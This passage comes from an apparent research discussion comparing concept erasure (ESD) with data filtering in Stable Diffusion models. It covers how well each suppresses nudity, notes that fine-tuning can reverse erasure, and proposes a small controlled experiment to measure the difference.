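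Filters miss some unwanted training data, and models can combine what they learn from the rest. In the ESD team's test, Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, still produced about three times as many images flagged for nudity as the ESD model did. The test used plain prompts and no fine-tuning, so it compares how much each approach suppressed at release but doesn't show which would last longer under further training. ESD is one of the methods that harmless training reverses most easily.

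Filtering offers less protection against someone who has pictures of the concept, because fine-tuning can teach a model new concepts. *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* notes that malicious fine-tuning can make a model produce harmful images despite unlearning or data cleaning. A filtered model might need more pictures or more training steps, and that difference would measure how much filtering helps.

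Comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 can't show whether erasure survives further training as well as data filtering does, since the two models differ in more than their data. A fair experiment would train two models identically, except that the target concept is filtered out of one model's data. It would then erase the concept from the unfiltered model and fine-tune both on the same images, first harmless ones and then pictures of the target. Pham and colleagues' digit models, one trained with zeros and one without, suggest that researchers could run this experiment at a small scale with little compute.
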